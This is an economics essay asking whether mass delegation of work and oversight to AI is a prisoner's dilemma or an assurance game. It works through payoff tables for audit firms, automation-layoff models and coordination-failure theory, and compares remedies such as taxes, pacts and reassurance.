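# Mass delegation to AI: prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

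## The two games and the choice between keeping and delegating

Mass delegation to AI happens when many people and organizations hand work and judgment to AI systems at the same time and give up the ability to do or check that work themselves. Many people say they would prefer a world with less of it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard models of a group that ends up with an outcome its members do not want. In a prisoner's dilemma, each member does better by delegating, no matter what the others do. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each member prefers to keep the work as long as enough others keep theirs, and delegates only when they do not. In both games everyone may end up delegating and regretting it, so the two can look identical from outside.

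### Two audit firms

Suppose two audit firms compete for the same clients, and both already run most of their checks with AI. Each has to decide whether to continue employing and training people who can do an audit without AI and can tell when the software has got one wrong. A firm *keeps* if it continues to pay for such people and *delegates* if it lets them go. A firm can use AI for nearly everything and still keep, as long as someone on staff can catch bad work and redo it.

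A firm can get one of four results, which game theorists label with conventional letters. The numbers here are invented, and higher is better.

| | The other firm keeps | The other firm delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm keeps** | R = 4 | S = 0 |
| **This firm delegates** | T = 5 in the first version, 3 in the second | P = 2 |

If both firms keep the work, they spend a lot on salaries, but investors trust the audited accounts and pay for them, so each firm gets R (the "reward"). If both delegate, costs fall and fees fall with them, and errors that nobody at either firm can see make audits less valuable to everyone, so each gets P (the "punishment"). If only one delegates, it undercuts its rival and gets T (the "temptation"), while the rival still has to pay its staff and gets S (the "sucker's payoff").

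The first case is T = 5, where a lone delegator saves the salaries and still benefits from the public trust that the other firm's staff sustain. If the other firm keeps, delegating gives 5 and keeping gives 4. If the other firm delegates, delegating gives 2 and keeping gives 0. Delegating is better either way, so it is a *dominant strategy*, a choice that is best for a party whatever the others choose. Both firms therefore delegate and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by keeping. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance doesn't help, because a firm certain that its rival would keep would still gain a point by delegating.

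The game changes if T falls to 3 and the other payoffs stay the same. T might fall because clients leave a firm whose work nobody checks. They can do that only while the other firm still has people who check, so P doesn't change. A firm now does better to keep if its rival keeps (4 against 3), but still does better to delegate if its rival delegates (2 against 0), so neither choice is dominant. There are two *equilibria*, meaning pairs of choices from which neither firm can gain by changing its own choice alone. In one, both firms keep, and in the other, both delegate. In theory there is a third, in which each firm picks at random and keeps two times in three, but any small shift in expectations moves the firms away from it. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt. *From Tragedy to Win-win* (Bruns 2018) describes the general rule that swapping the ranks of the best and second-best payoffs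 in a prisoner's dilemma produces a stag hunt.

In the second version, a firm's choice depends on p, the probability it assigns to the other firm keeping. On average, keeping is worth 4p and delegating is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Keeping is at least as good as delegating when 4p ≥ 2 + p, so p must be at least two-thirds.

Two-thirds is a high threshold. A firm that has no idea what its rival will do, and so treats both choices as equally likely, expects 2 from keeping and 2.5 from delegating, so it delegates. The choice that is better on even odds is called *risk-dominant*. Here that is delegating, even though both firms would be better off at the other equilibrium and neither would gain by leaving it. Delegating is risk-dominant because a firm that delegates when the other keeps loses R − T, or one point, while a firm that keeps when the other delegates loses P − S, or two points.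 Keeping would become risk-dominant only if T fell below 2, or if something reduced the loss from keeping alone enough to raise S above 1.

### From two firms to many

Delegation in practice involves thousands of parties. For such cases, Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, plotted the payoff to each of two choices against the number of other people making a given choice. A party's decision depends only on the gap between the two curves. Let x be the share of the others who delegate, from 0 to 1, and let g(x) be the *net gain from delegating*, which is a party's payoff from delegating minus its payoff from keeping when a share x of the others delegate.

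The situation is a prisoner's dilemma if g(x) is positive at every x, so that Schelling's two curves never cross. It is an assurance game if g is negative at x = 0 and positive at x = 1, so that keeping is better when everyone else keeps and delegating is better when everyone else delegates. In that case g passes through zero at some share in between, called the *switching point*, where a party is indifferent between the two choices.

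Both definitions need the further condition that every party prefers the world where all keep to the world where all delegate. If everyone were better off with everyone delegating, AI would simply be a better way to do the work, and there would be no collective problem to solve. Universal keeping need not be the best arrangement of all. *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (Hammond, 2008) gives the example of voting, where it is rarely optimal for everyone to vote, only for enough people to. An economy may likewise need enough auditors who can work unaided, spread over enough firms, and lose little if some firms have none.

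The audit numbers carry over to a large industry if each firm's payoff is an average over all its rivals. In the first version, delegating pays 5 − 3x and keeping pays 4 − 4x, so g(x) = 1 + x. This is always positive and rises with x, so the more firms delegate, the more a firm loses by keeping. In the second version, delegating pays 3 − x, so g(x) = 3x − 1, which is zero at x = 1/3. A firm therefore wants to keep as long as at least two-thirds of the others do, the same threshold as before.

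Because of the switching point, where an industry ends up in the second version depends on how many of its firms already delegate. If a quarter do, the industry will drift back toward keeping, because the delegators find that they would do better with staff. If 40 percent do, the same industry, with the same firms and payoffs, drifts the other way until no one keeps. The drift back toward keeping assumes that a firm can rebuild competence about as easily as it dismissed it, but training an auditor takes years.

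Schelling also asked how large a group must be to gain by cooperating while everyone else does as they please. In the audit industry, firms that keep get 4 − 4x, which exceeds the 2 they would get under universal delegation once more than half of all firms are keeping. In the dilemma, a coalition of that size benefits its members, but each would do even better by leaving, however large the coalition grows. In the assurance game, members have the same incentive to leave when between one-half and two-thirds of firms are keeping. Above two-thirds, members want to stay and outsiders want to join. An assurance game therefore works like a dilemma between one-half and two-thirds, and a pact that stops growing in that range needs something to keep its members from leaving.

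### Where the two games come from

The stag hunt takes its name from a short passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1754). He imagines early people hunting a deer together. Each man understands that he has to stay at his post, but if a hare comes within reach he chases it, and cares little that his companions lose their deer because of him.

Rousseau did not say what a hare was worth compared with a share of the deer. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Skyrms (2001) assigns values to both. A hare is worth 3 whatever the others do, a share in a successful deer hunt is worth 4, and hunting deer alone brings in nothing. With these payoffs, a hunter who trusts his companions hunts deer, and one who thinks they are as likely to leave as to stay hunts hare. Skyrms also allows a looser version in which a hare hunter does slightly better when the other man hunts deer, because there is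 less competition for hares. The second audit version has this looser form, since delegating is worth 3 when the other firm keeps and 2 when it delegates.

He mostly found that populations have trouble moving from hunting hares to hunting deer. In models where players drift toward the most successful strategy and occasionally make random mistakes, the population spends almost all its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium, which for these payoffs is hare hunting. He found an exception when players can choose their partners and change them faster than they change habits. Deer hunters then find one another and prosper, and the others may start to copy them. Audit firms resemble this population to the extent that clients can tell which firms keep and can take their business there.

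The distinction between the two games as social problems goes back to the economist Amartya Sen's *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967), a paper on how much a society should save for the future. In Hammond's restatement, Sen's "isolation paradox" is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Each person does strictly better by not cooperating, yet all would prefer that everyone cooperated. In the "assurance problem", cooperating is a player's best reply if every other player cooperates, but defecting is better if even one does not.

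Sen's condition is much stricter than the one above, where a firm needed two-thirds of the others to keep. In his assurance problem, g(x) is negative only at x = 0. Suppose an audit firm has ten rivals and the payoffs of the second version, but a single delegator among the ten is enough to spoil things for those who keep. The firm must now be two-thirds sure that all ten will keep. If it judges the rivals independently, it has to think each of them about 96 percent likely to keep. David Hume described this difficulty in the eighteenth century, in a passage that Skyrms quotes about how two neighbors can agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand can hardly do so. Whether real delegation looks more like Sen's version or the milder one depends on how much harm a few delegators do to everybody else.

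### Why the diagnosis matters

The larger worry behind the question is gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state that doesn't require any AI system to seize power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that these institutions serve people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because the institutions cannot run without human labor and thought. Labor's share of American national income has stayed near 60 percent for over a century, and a state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has an incentive to look after them. If AI replaces that work, institutions will no longer depend on people, and people's deliberate control over them will weaken. Wealth that no longer depends on workers can then buy influence over laws and culture, which removes more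 of the obstacles to replacing them. Kulveit and colleagues think the resulting loss of influence could be permanent, and write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes the mechanisms in this scenario and in a related one by Kasirzadeh.

Much of the argument rests on competition. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind firms that cede control to AI, and those that resist to give way eventually to those that do not. If so, a firm that keeps does worse than a rival that delegates (T is above S), and holding out alone is ruinous (P is above S). Both statements are true in both versions of the audit example, so they do not establish a prisoner's dilemma. The versions differ only in whether a firm gains by being the first to delegate while everyone else still keeps (T is above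 R), and evidence that holdouts suffer in a market full of delegators cannot settle that question.

A second mechanism in the paper, "anticipatory disinvestment", depends more explicitly on expectations. Firms and workers stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to take it over, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes the takeover more likely. Such a self-fulfilling expectation fits the assurance game well, although it could also arise in a prisoner's dilemma.

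The remedy for mass delegation depends on which game it is. Schelling divided collective problems into two groups. In the first, the better outcome holds by itself once people reach it or confidently expect it, and communication alone may be enough to get them there. The second, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, needs coercion, an enforceable contract or some way of making each person's choice conditional on everyone else's. In the first version of the audit-firm example, a fine on delegating has to exceed 2 before keeping becomes the dominant choice. A fine between 1 and 2 turns the dilemma into an assurance game, in which the firms still have to trust each other. In the second version, no fine is needed if the firms trust each other, and if they don't, a fine above 0.5 makes keeping the risk-dominant choice. Pledges and public reporting accomplish nothing in a true dilemma if they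 leave the payoffs unchanged, and extensive inspections and penalties are wasted on people who only need to hear that the others are willing to cooperate.

The same dispute has arisen over the race to build superintelligent AI, which is a different choice from delegating to it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post from 2026, uses the same four letters and lets T depend on the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, racing alone stops being attractive once the probability of losing control passes 10 percent. Above that level the game is a stag hunt, and the post concludes that a treaty would need verification and assurance but, strictly speaking, not enforcement. The post is right that a good equilibrium exists in that case, but reaching it is harder, as the example of the audit firm with even odds shows.

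People's own explanations of what they do can fit either game. The hockey players in Schelling's title mostly played without helmets around 1969. One told *Newsweek* that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't "because the other guys don't". He said that if the league made helmets compulsory, everyone would wear one and nobody would mind. Some players feared ridicule, which would fade as helmets spread, and that suggests an assurance game. Many believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and if that was true however many others wore one, the game was a dilemma. Telling the two games apart would have required asking the players whether they would wear a helmet if everybody else already did.

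## The dilemma reading: delegating pays whatever others do

The dilemma reading of mass delegation depends on a firm gaining by delegating before any competitor does. The usual reason given is that the firm keeps all the savings while most of the harm falls on others. Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model this mathematically in *The AI Layoff Trap*, where the harm is that laid-off workers have less money to spend.

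### Firms that lay off each other's customers

The model has N identical firms that sell the same product. Each firm chooses what share of its tasks to move from workers to AI. A worker costs w per task and AI costs c, so automating a task saves s = w − c. The worker who loses the task recovers a fraction η (eta) of the lost income from a new job or benefits, and workers spend a fraction λ (lambda) of their income on the industry's product. Each automated task therefore removes ℓ = λ(1 − η)w of spending from the industry. The firms divide total spending equally, so the firm that automated the task loses only ℓ/N, and its rivals lose the rest. Automation also has an integration cost, which grows with the square of the automated share at a rate set by the constant k.

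Let a be the share of its tasks that a firm automates. Compared with a world without automation, its profit per task changes by

s·a − (ℓ/N)·a − (k/2)·a² − (ℓ/N) × (the sum of its rivals' automated shares).

Rivals' automation affects only the last term, a loss that may be large but that the firm can't change. The firm therefore automates until the extra saving, s, equals its own share of the resulting loss in demand, ℓ/N, plus the extra integration cost, k·a. This happens at a = (s − ℓ/N)/k. That rate doesn't depend on how much rivals automate, so choosing it is a dominant strategy. If the firms set one common rate to maximize their joint profit, they would count the whole loss ℓ and automate less, stopping at (s − ℓ)/k.

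In one of Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrations, AI costs 30 percent of the wage, λ is 0.5, η is 0.3 and k equals the wage. Setting the wage at 1 gives s = 0.70 and ℓ = 0.35. The profit formula gives the last column below.

| | Share of tasks each firm automates | Gain in profit, as a percentage of the original wage bill |
|---|---|---|
| Jointly best for the firms | 35% | 6.1% |
| Two firms choosing separately | 52.5% | 4.6% |
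| Seven firms | 65% | 1.6% |
| Very many firms | approaches 70% | approaches 0 |

In a crowded industry, firms automate twice as many of their workers' tasks as is jointly best for the firms, and end up with the profits they had before AI. If keeping means automating 35 percent of tasks and delegating means automating 70 percent, the net gain from delegating, g(x), is about 6 percent of the wage bill at every x. A monopolist would stop at 35 percent because it would bear all the lost demand itself, so the model predicts the worst over-automation in fragmented industries rather than among dominant firms.

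The jointly best rate in this example is well above zero, so the firms' dilemma is about how much to automate. Falk and Tsoukalas also solve an all-or-nothing version without integration costs. There, full automation is dominant if s exceeds ℓ/N, and it leaves every firm worse off than no automation if s is less than ℓ. Suppose AI costs 80 percent of the wage and there are ten firms, with λ and η as before. A firm that automates alone gains 16.5 percent of its wage bill. If all ten automate, each loses 15 percent, and a firm that doesn't automate when the other nine do loses 31.5 percent. These payoffs form an exact prisoner's dilemma. But with the same λ and η, it exists only while AI costs more than 65 percent of the wage. Below that, full automation by every firm makes owners better off and workers worse off. Even then, some over-automation remains wherever integration is costly.

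The model has no customers who value human work. If customers paid extra for each task done by a person, say 20 percent of the wage, the saving from automating would fall from 0.70 to 0.50. Firms in a large industry would then automate 50 percent of tasks, and the jointly best rate would fall to 15 percent. The gap between the two rates would still be 35 points, and firms would still have a dominant strategy. If the premium were larger than the saving, the dominant strategy would be to keep tasks with people. The situation could become an assurance game only if the premium depended on what other firms do, as it did in the second audit example.

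### What the firms lose in common

In this model, the loss that firms share is a fall in consumer demand. A task yields the same output whether a person or an AI does it, nobody needs to check the AI's work, and a firm that has automated never regrets losing the people who understood the work. The model therefore supports the dilemma reading directly for layoffs, but only indirectly for competence and oversight.

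Economists dispute the demand story too. *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* criticizes a popular scenario in which layoffs and falling spending feed each other without limit. The essay argues that falling prices would naturally limit this spiral, because people buy more as output gets cheaper. In the layoff model, total spending fixes the firms' total revenue, so lower prices let customers buy more goods without bringing the firms more money. Falk and Tsoukalas accept that their accounts understate this gain to consumers. Lower prices would weaken the firms' dilemma only if they also drew in spending from elsewhere, which would make ℓ smaller.

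Falk and Tsoukalas argue that shrinking profits during mass layoffs would be a sign of the trap, since cost-cutting technology should raise profits. They wrote in 2026 that layoffs were not yet large enough for this sign to appear. The flat g(x) also depends on the assumption that lost demand hurts a firm equally whether or not it has automated. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) drops that assumption and finds two equilibria with the same demand channel.

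### Whether lost competence has the same form

An audit firm that dismisses its staff does little damage to the demand for auditing, because auditors buy few audits, but it reduces the supply of people who can tell when an audit is wrong. This creates the same kind of dilemma only if the firm keeps the saving and most of the loss falls on others.

A firm that gives up its competent staff saves s but bears a private loss b, because some errors reach its own clients and it has no one to fall back on when the AI fails. It also does damage h to the profession, which N firms share equally. If the damage from each firm adds up, delegating pays whatever others do when s − b is greater than h/N, and every firm is worse off if all delegate when s − b is less than h. With invented values of 10 for s, 2 for b and 30 for h in an industry of twenty firms, each firm gains 6.5 by delegating, but if all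 twenty do it, each loses 22. A large enough b removes the dilemma. If b were 9, a firm would lose 0.5 by delegating and would keep its staff out of self-interest.

*The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (2026) argues that an organization that cuts an entry-level post keeps all of the savings in salary and training, while the resulting loss of expertise is spread over every organization that relies on the profession. AI deployment itself depends on that expertise, since experts have to validate the output, and future validators would have trained in the posts being cut.

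*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models firms' investment in skill when AI is improving and workers can leave. It draws on Gary Becker's 1962 argument that a firm has no reason to pay for general skills, because workers can take them to a competitor. Becker concluded that trainees pay instead, by accepting low wages while they learn, and that firms and workers share only the cost of skills specific to one firm. This complicates the dilemma reading, because if trainees pay for their own training, a profession can keep training new members without any firm making a sacrifice.

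AI may stop novices from trading their labor for mentoring, as they do in the model of *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025). Automating entry-level work makes that labor worth less. Novices would accept lower wages to make up the difference, but wages cannot fall below zero, and novices cannot borrow against what they will earn as experts. As a result, too few of them learn from the best experts. In the model, this loss comes from the floor on wages, so although it resembles a tragedy of the commons, loans to trainees could in principle repair it without anyone restraining the firms. A shortage of junior posts is therefore weak evidence that employers face a prisoner's dilemma.

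The private loss b might also be small if a firm doesn't need its own senior people because the AI vendor's shared model keeps improving without them. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) considers this objection and accepts that the firm then risks only the knowledge specific to itself. But if every firm reasons this way, the only people still practicing are the vendor's contractors and those who work without AI. The model can generate its own practice where answers are easy to check, but not for judgments where feedback is slow and ambiguous. For example, an audit that misses a fraud may look fine for years.

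General professional judgment therefore fits the dilemma fairly well, since one firm's staff are a tiny part of the supply and rivals can hire them away. Knowledge of a firm's own systems and clients fits it badly, because the firm itself bears the loss when that knowledge disappears. Oversight is in between. A firm pays for an unchecked error if the client can trace it and sue, but otherwise the loss falls on investors, lenders and everyone else who relied on the accounts. Rivals' choices are also unlikely to cancel out fully, as they do in the layoff model, because a firm that regrets delegating can hire competent people back only if others have kept some. It is still a dilemma if delegating remains the better choice at every x, but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee this.

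### Individual users and large groups

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, extends the argument from firms to people who use AI in their own work. A responsible user delegates low-stakes tasks and verifies the output when it matters, while a delegative user aims for volume and accepts whatever looks good enough. Hila ranks the payoffs as in a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. The shared loss involves competence much more directly than in the layoff model, because undetected errors spread and people gradually lose the ability to evaluate AI output.

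Hila assumes this ordering without deriving or measuring it. Hila's account of AI output as a signal offers some support for the important part, that T exceeds R. Fluent, confident text looks competent whether or not it is right, which shifts the work of checking to the recipient. A lone delegator saves that effort and, if nobody can tell the difference, keeps the reputation of someone who checks.

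Hila also describes a "delegation lock-in", in which responsible users give in because abstaining puts them at a disadvantage once most others have adopted the faster method. This supports only the weaker claim that P is above S, which is true in both games. Hila's formula for the value of delegating also includes a benefit that grows with the number of people who already delegate. The first delegator gets none of this benefit, so delegating first is worthwhile only if the saved effort alone justifies it.

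Hila bases the claim that large groups are especially vulnerable on the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson argued that people contribute to a common good when their own share of the benefit exceeds their own cost. That share shrinks as the group grows, so members of large groups prefer to free ride, enjoying the good without contributing. Small groups can often organize themselves, but large ones need some form of coercion. In the competence example, with s − b at 8 and h at 30, a firm in an industry of three bears 10 of the damage it does and keeps its staff, while a firm in an industry of four bears 7.5 and delegates.

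In a second table, Hila models a small team, such as students on a joint project or the staff of a start-up, as playing a coordination game rather than a dilemma. The game is over disclosing AI use and recording where material came from. Each member does best by following the same norm as the others, and all do best if the norm is strict. Talking it over can be enough in a small team, because everyone wants the product to be good and lives with the result if it isn't.

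### Firms of unequal size

The layoff model and Hila's table both assume identical players, but real industries contain both large and small firms. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) studies unequal firms in a related game about what to do when productivity rises. A firm can restrain itself by cutting working hours while keeping output the same, or expand by keeping its hours and producing more. Total industry revenue is fixed and divided among firms in proportion to their output. If every firm expands, market shares don't change, so the firms have paid for longer operating hours and the workers have lost leisure for nothing.

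Dasdan proved that this bad outcome is the only equilibrium if and only if every firm would lose more revenue than it would save in operating costs by restraining alone while all its rivals expand. This condition is easy to meet when operating costs are low. For example, if productivity rises by half, all firms produce the same amount per hour, and hourly costs take 20 percent of industry revenue, the condition holds unless one firm has more than about 86 percent of the market. If hourly costs take 80 percent, that limit falls to about 27 percent.

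For a bad outcome to be the only equilibrium among identical firms, expanding must be dominant for all of them. Among unequal firms, it can be enough for expanding to be dominant for one. In Dasdan's example, one firm has three-quarters of the market and a smaller rival has the rest. The large firm has the preferences of an assurance game. It does better by restraining if the small firm restrains (62.5 against 60.7) and by expanding if the small firm expands (50 against 47.5). The small firm does better by expanding whether the large firm restrains (27.5 against 18.75) or expands (12.5 against 8.0). The large firm can foresee this, so it expands too. They end up with payoffs of 50 and 12.5, when mutual restraint would have given them 62.5 and 18.75.

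So one player with a dominant strategy can be enough to ruin an arrangement that the other would gladly honor. A promise from the small firm is useless to the large firm, which knows the small firm would break it. The example also suggests that enforcement sometimes needs to target only one player, since the large firm would restrain itself voluntarily if a penalty made the small firm do so.

### Why agreements to restrain do not enforce themselves

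Firms in any of these dilemmas could try to agree on restraint, since all of them would profit from it. Falk and Tsoukalas argue that such a pact would fail even if negotiating were effortless and everyone understood the problem, because automating would still be each firm's best choice whatever the others did. They add that each firm's contribution to the common loss is too small to be worth negotiating over, and that rivals cannot observe how much of its work a firm has automated, so they cannot write a contract that limits it.

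Partial pacts help in proportion to their size. If five firms out of ten maximize their joint profit, they take account of half the lost demand. With the parameters used above, they automate 52.5 percent of their tasks, while the five outsiders stay at 66.5 percent. Only a pact of all ten lowers automation to 35 percent. A deal between a firm and its own workers doesn't achieve this either, because much of the loss falls on other firms, which aren't part of the deal.

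The all-or-nothing argument applies to a game that firms play once, but real firms meet year after year. They could cooperate until they catch someone delegating, and then all delegate for good. Dasdan proved when this threat works. Let τ be the gain from cheating, T − R, divided by the gain from cooperation, R − P, and let ψ be the chance of catching a cheater in each period. For the threat to work, a firm must value next period's profit at no less than τ/(τ + ψ) of this period's. In the first version of the audit example, τ is one-half. If detection is certain, firms need to value next year's profit at only a third of this year's. If the chance of detection is one in ten, they need to value it at 83 percent, and a firm that discounts the future at 10 percent a year does.

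Repetition can thus get two audit firms out of a prisoner's dilemma without outside enforcement, but it does less for larger groups. In Dasdan's illustration with ten identical firms, τ is about 5.4, and the required value is 84 percent even if cheaters are always caught. If the chance of catching a cheater is one in ten, the required value rises to 98 percent, which few firms would meet on a yearly basis. The result also assumes that there are no false alarms. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found communities that had protected shared resources by their own rules, but these communities tended to be small, with clear boundaries, monitoring and penalties that rose with repeated offenses.

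Falk and Tsoukalas also argue that repetition would not help because automation is largely irreversible, so retaliation cannot undo it. This seems less persuasive than their point about observation. The threat of retaliation can deter a firm from automating even if retaliation could not reverse the automation. But deterrence does require that others find out, and a firm can stop training people to check the AI long before any outsider notices.

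Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that a remedy has to change whether automating one more task is profitable for each firm. A basic income or a tax on profits doesn't do this. A tax of ℓ(1 − 1/N) on each automated task equals the loss the firm causes its rivals, so the firm then chooses the cooperative rate of automation. With their parameters, the tax is 17.5 percent of the wage for two firms and approaches 35 percent as the number of firms grows.

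In one version of their abstract, Falk and Tsoukalas wrote that "only" such a tax can eliminate the problem. The word was gone when Ganz (2026) quoted the abstract in August in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I.* The weaker wording fits the model better, since over-automation also disappears if displaced workers recover all their lost income. Falk and Tsoukalas think full recovery is unlikely, because workers displaced in the past suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. To levy the tax, the authorities must be able to measure automation, and Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll and procurement records. The authorities could learn from these records that an audit firm had replaced half its staff, but not whether the remaining staff could still recognize a bad audit.

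## The assurance reading: keeping people pays if enough others keep them

In the layoff model, a fall in consumer spending costs a firm the same amount whether or not it has automated, so rivals' choices never change what the firm should do. Soumen Banerjee and Jianguo Wang change this assumption in *The Reverse Big Push*, a model of local service firms such as law practices, design studios and accounting offices. Like *The AI Layoff Trap*, it links firms through the wages their workers spend, but it can produce an assurance game.

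### How one firm's payroll supports another firm's team

Every firm in the model already uses frontier AI. Each firm can keep a full team of specialists who work with the AI, or let the AI take over the tasks of a share d of the team. The firm pays the team's salaries whether business is good or bad, but the AI supplier charges by usage, so the cost of AI rises and falls with sales.

The team also improves the work by tailoring it to the client, checking it and taking responsibility for it. Clients can always buy a generic AI service elsewhere, so how far a firm can charge above the generic price depends on how much better its service is. A firm with a team charges more for each job, so it spends a smaller share of its revenue on AI.

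Banerjee and Wang use symbols rather than numbers, so these figures are only an illustration. Suppose a firm with a team has 70 cents of each dollar of sales left after paying for AI, and an automated firm has 50 cents. A full team costs $100 a year, and AI can replace 57 percent of the team. Keeping the full team earns 20 cents more on each dollar of sales but costs $57 more in salaries, so it pays if annual sales are above $285.

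Whether sales reach 285 depends on the other firms. Suppose clients from outside the region spend 250 at each firm, and local workers spend half their wages on local services. If every firm keeps its team, wages of 100 per firm add 50 to each firm's sales, bringing them to 300. If every firm automates, wages fall to 43 per firm, the savings go to owners who live elsewhere, and each firm's sales drop to 271.5. The firm's yearly profits are as follows.

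| | All other firms keep | All other firms automate |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm keeps** | 110 | 90.05 |
| **This firm automates** | 107 | 92.75 |

This is an assurance game. The net gain from delegating is g(x) = 5.7x − 3, where x is the share of other firms that have automated, and it reaches zero at about 53 percent. Each firm is too small to affect total demand, so a firm that keeps its team does so purely for its own profit. Other firms' layoffs change its decision because a lost dollar of sales costs a firm with a team 70 cents but an automated firm only 50.

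In general, there are two stable outcomes when the salaries a firm could save are more than the better margin would earn in the shrunken market but less than it would earn in the full one. Banerjee and Wang prove that in all such cases every firm profits more if all keep their teams than if all automate.

### When the game turns back into a dilemma

Automating is a dominant strategy if the salaries it saves are worth more than the better margin from keeping people, even when every other firm keeps its people. Better AI can bring this about and turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma. If an automated firm's margin rises by just two cents on the dollar, from 50 to 52, and nothing else changes, a lone automator earns 113 while the firms that keep their people earn 110. If all automate, each earns about 98.

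| What an automated firm has left from each dollar of sales | Resulting game |
|---|---|
| Less than 49 cents | Keeping is dominant |
| 49 to 51 cents | Assurance game |
| 51 to 56 cents | Prisoner's dilemma |
| More than 56 cents | Every firm earns more if all automate |

With these figures, the dilemma covers a wider range than the assurance game, and an industry would move from one to the other as AI steadily improved. The assurance range is narrow not just because of the figures chosen. When wages are fixed and owners live elsewhere, its width, measured in the share of the team that AI can replace, is roughly proportional to the square of the team's margin advantage, so a small advantage leaves very little room for two outcomes.

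An industry may also switch to automating before the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Banerjee and Wang show that if business conditions fluctuate and firms can reorganize very often, the industry settles on the risk-dominant choice. Keeping people is narrowly risk-dominant at a margin of 50 cents, but automating is risk-dominant at 50.5 cents, even though universal keeping is still an equilibrium and still more profitable.

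Cheaper AI does not have this effect, because a lower price for AI usage also lowers the price of the generic service that firms compete against, leaving both margins unchanged. The effect depends on how much AI a job needs and how good the result is. By the same logic, a tax that raised the price of AI usage for everyone would not change either margin.

The range also depends on displaced workers' earnings, wage flexibility and where the firms' owners live. If displaced workers quickly recover about 47 percent of their lost earnings and spend them locally, automating stops being an equilibrium in the example and every firm keeps its team. Flexible wages also narrow the range, because layoffs make the remaining specialists cheaper to employ. Local ownership widens it: if all the owners live in the region, the example has two stable outcomes when AI can replace between 67 and 77 percent of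 the team, compared with 55 to 60 percent when they live elsewhere. Local owners spend the saved salaries nearby, but automated firms send more of each dollar to the AI supplier, and that money leaves the region whoever owns the firm.

### Coordination failure in economics

The paper's title refers to an older idea about poor countries. Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1989) modelled the economist Paul Rosenstein-Rodan's proposal that many sectors might industrialize profitably together even though none could break even by industrializing alone. Workers spend their factory wages on what other factories make. Such an economy needs a "big push" to reach the better equilibrium. With AI, the service economy starts in the better equilibrium, and the danger is that it will move to the worse one.

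Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, set out what such models have in common. They distinguish a *spillover*, where one person's actions affect how well off others are, from a *strategic complementarity*, where one person doing more of something makes it worthwhile for others to do more of it too. The layoff model has a spillover but no complementarity. The layoff paper acknowledges the resemblance to Cooper and John's framework, but points out that there is nothing for communication to resolve when players have a dominant strategy.

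Much of the case for keeping people establishes only a spillover, in which one firm's experts benefit a whole profession and everyone loses when they go. That is equally true in a prisoner's dilemma. An assurance game also needs a strong enough complementarity, meaning that each firm has more reason to keep people when others keep theirs. Cooper and John show that there can be several equilibria only if, at some level of retention, each party responds at least one-for-one to what the others do.

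Differences between firms make this condition harder to meet. In the example, a firm gains only 5.7 more from keeping its team when all other firms keep theirs than when none do. If the cost of keeping a team also differs between firms, and is spread evenly over a range wider than 5.7, the industry has just one equilibrium. Since 5.7 is less than 6 percent of a full payroll, real firms could easily differ by more.

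Complementarity still helps anyone who wants more firms to keep their teams, because it magnifies the effect of a change even when there is only one equilibrium, as Cooper and John prove. If the costs are spread over a range of 10 and only some firms keep their teams, each firm that a subsidy persuades to do so leads about 1.3 more firms to do the same. Economists are still developing the theory for ordinary recessions. *Coordinating business cycles* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2025) builds a quantitative model in which firms try to coordinate production and can end up in more than one equilibrium.

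Skyrms made a much broader case for the stag hunt, as the best simple model of a social contract. A set of social rules can last only if people have reason to follow it when others do. And people would not find it hard to leave a state without rules unless each had reason to stay in it while everyone else did. Both states must therefore be equilibria, as they are in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma played once. (Skyrms notes that repetition can turn the dilemma into a stag hunt.)

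This is a good reason to expect long-lived cooperation to be an assurance game, but a weaker reason to expect the same of keeping people in the age of AI. Employers used to train juniors partly because juniors did useful routine work, and that arrangement may not survive once AI does the work for less.

Skyrms was also pessimistic about moving a population from hares to deer, but he imagined one group that could make the move. Its central member, the Huntsman, deals with everyone and seldom changes habits. If the Huntsman switches to deer, everyone is probably hunting deer two rounds later. A large client or an insurer that deals with every firm in a profession might have similar influence. But such influence can also lead a group back to hares, and the group in the fable spends about half its time hunting them.

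### What reassurance can do before and after teams are gone

Banerjee and Wang also ask how an industry moves between the two outcomes when firms reorganize at different times. A firm has to live with its choice for a while, so it must guess what the market will look like in the meantime. Suppose each firm in the example can reorganize every five years on average, switching is free, and firms discount the future at 5 percent a year. If between 5 and 85 percent of firms still have teams, firms will rebuild if they expect others to rebuild, and automate if they expect others to automate. This is the strongest case for the assurance reading, because expectations alone can lead the same firms with the same technology to either outcome.

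Rebuilding a team costs money, however. In the example, a firm gains at most 3 a year by having a team, even when all the others have one. At a 5 percent discount rate that is worth 60, so no firm would pay more than 60 to rebuild. That is about one year's pay for the people whom AI replaced, and in a profession that takes years to learn, rebuilding could easily cost more. Firms that still have their teams don't face this cost, so credible reassurance could prevent a cascade of layoffs that it could not reverse.

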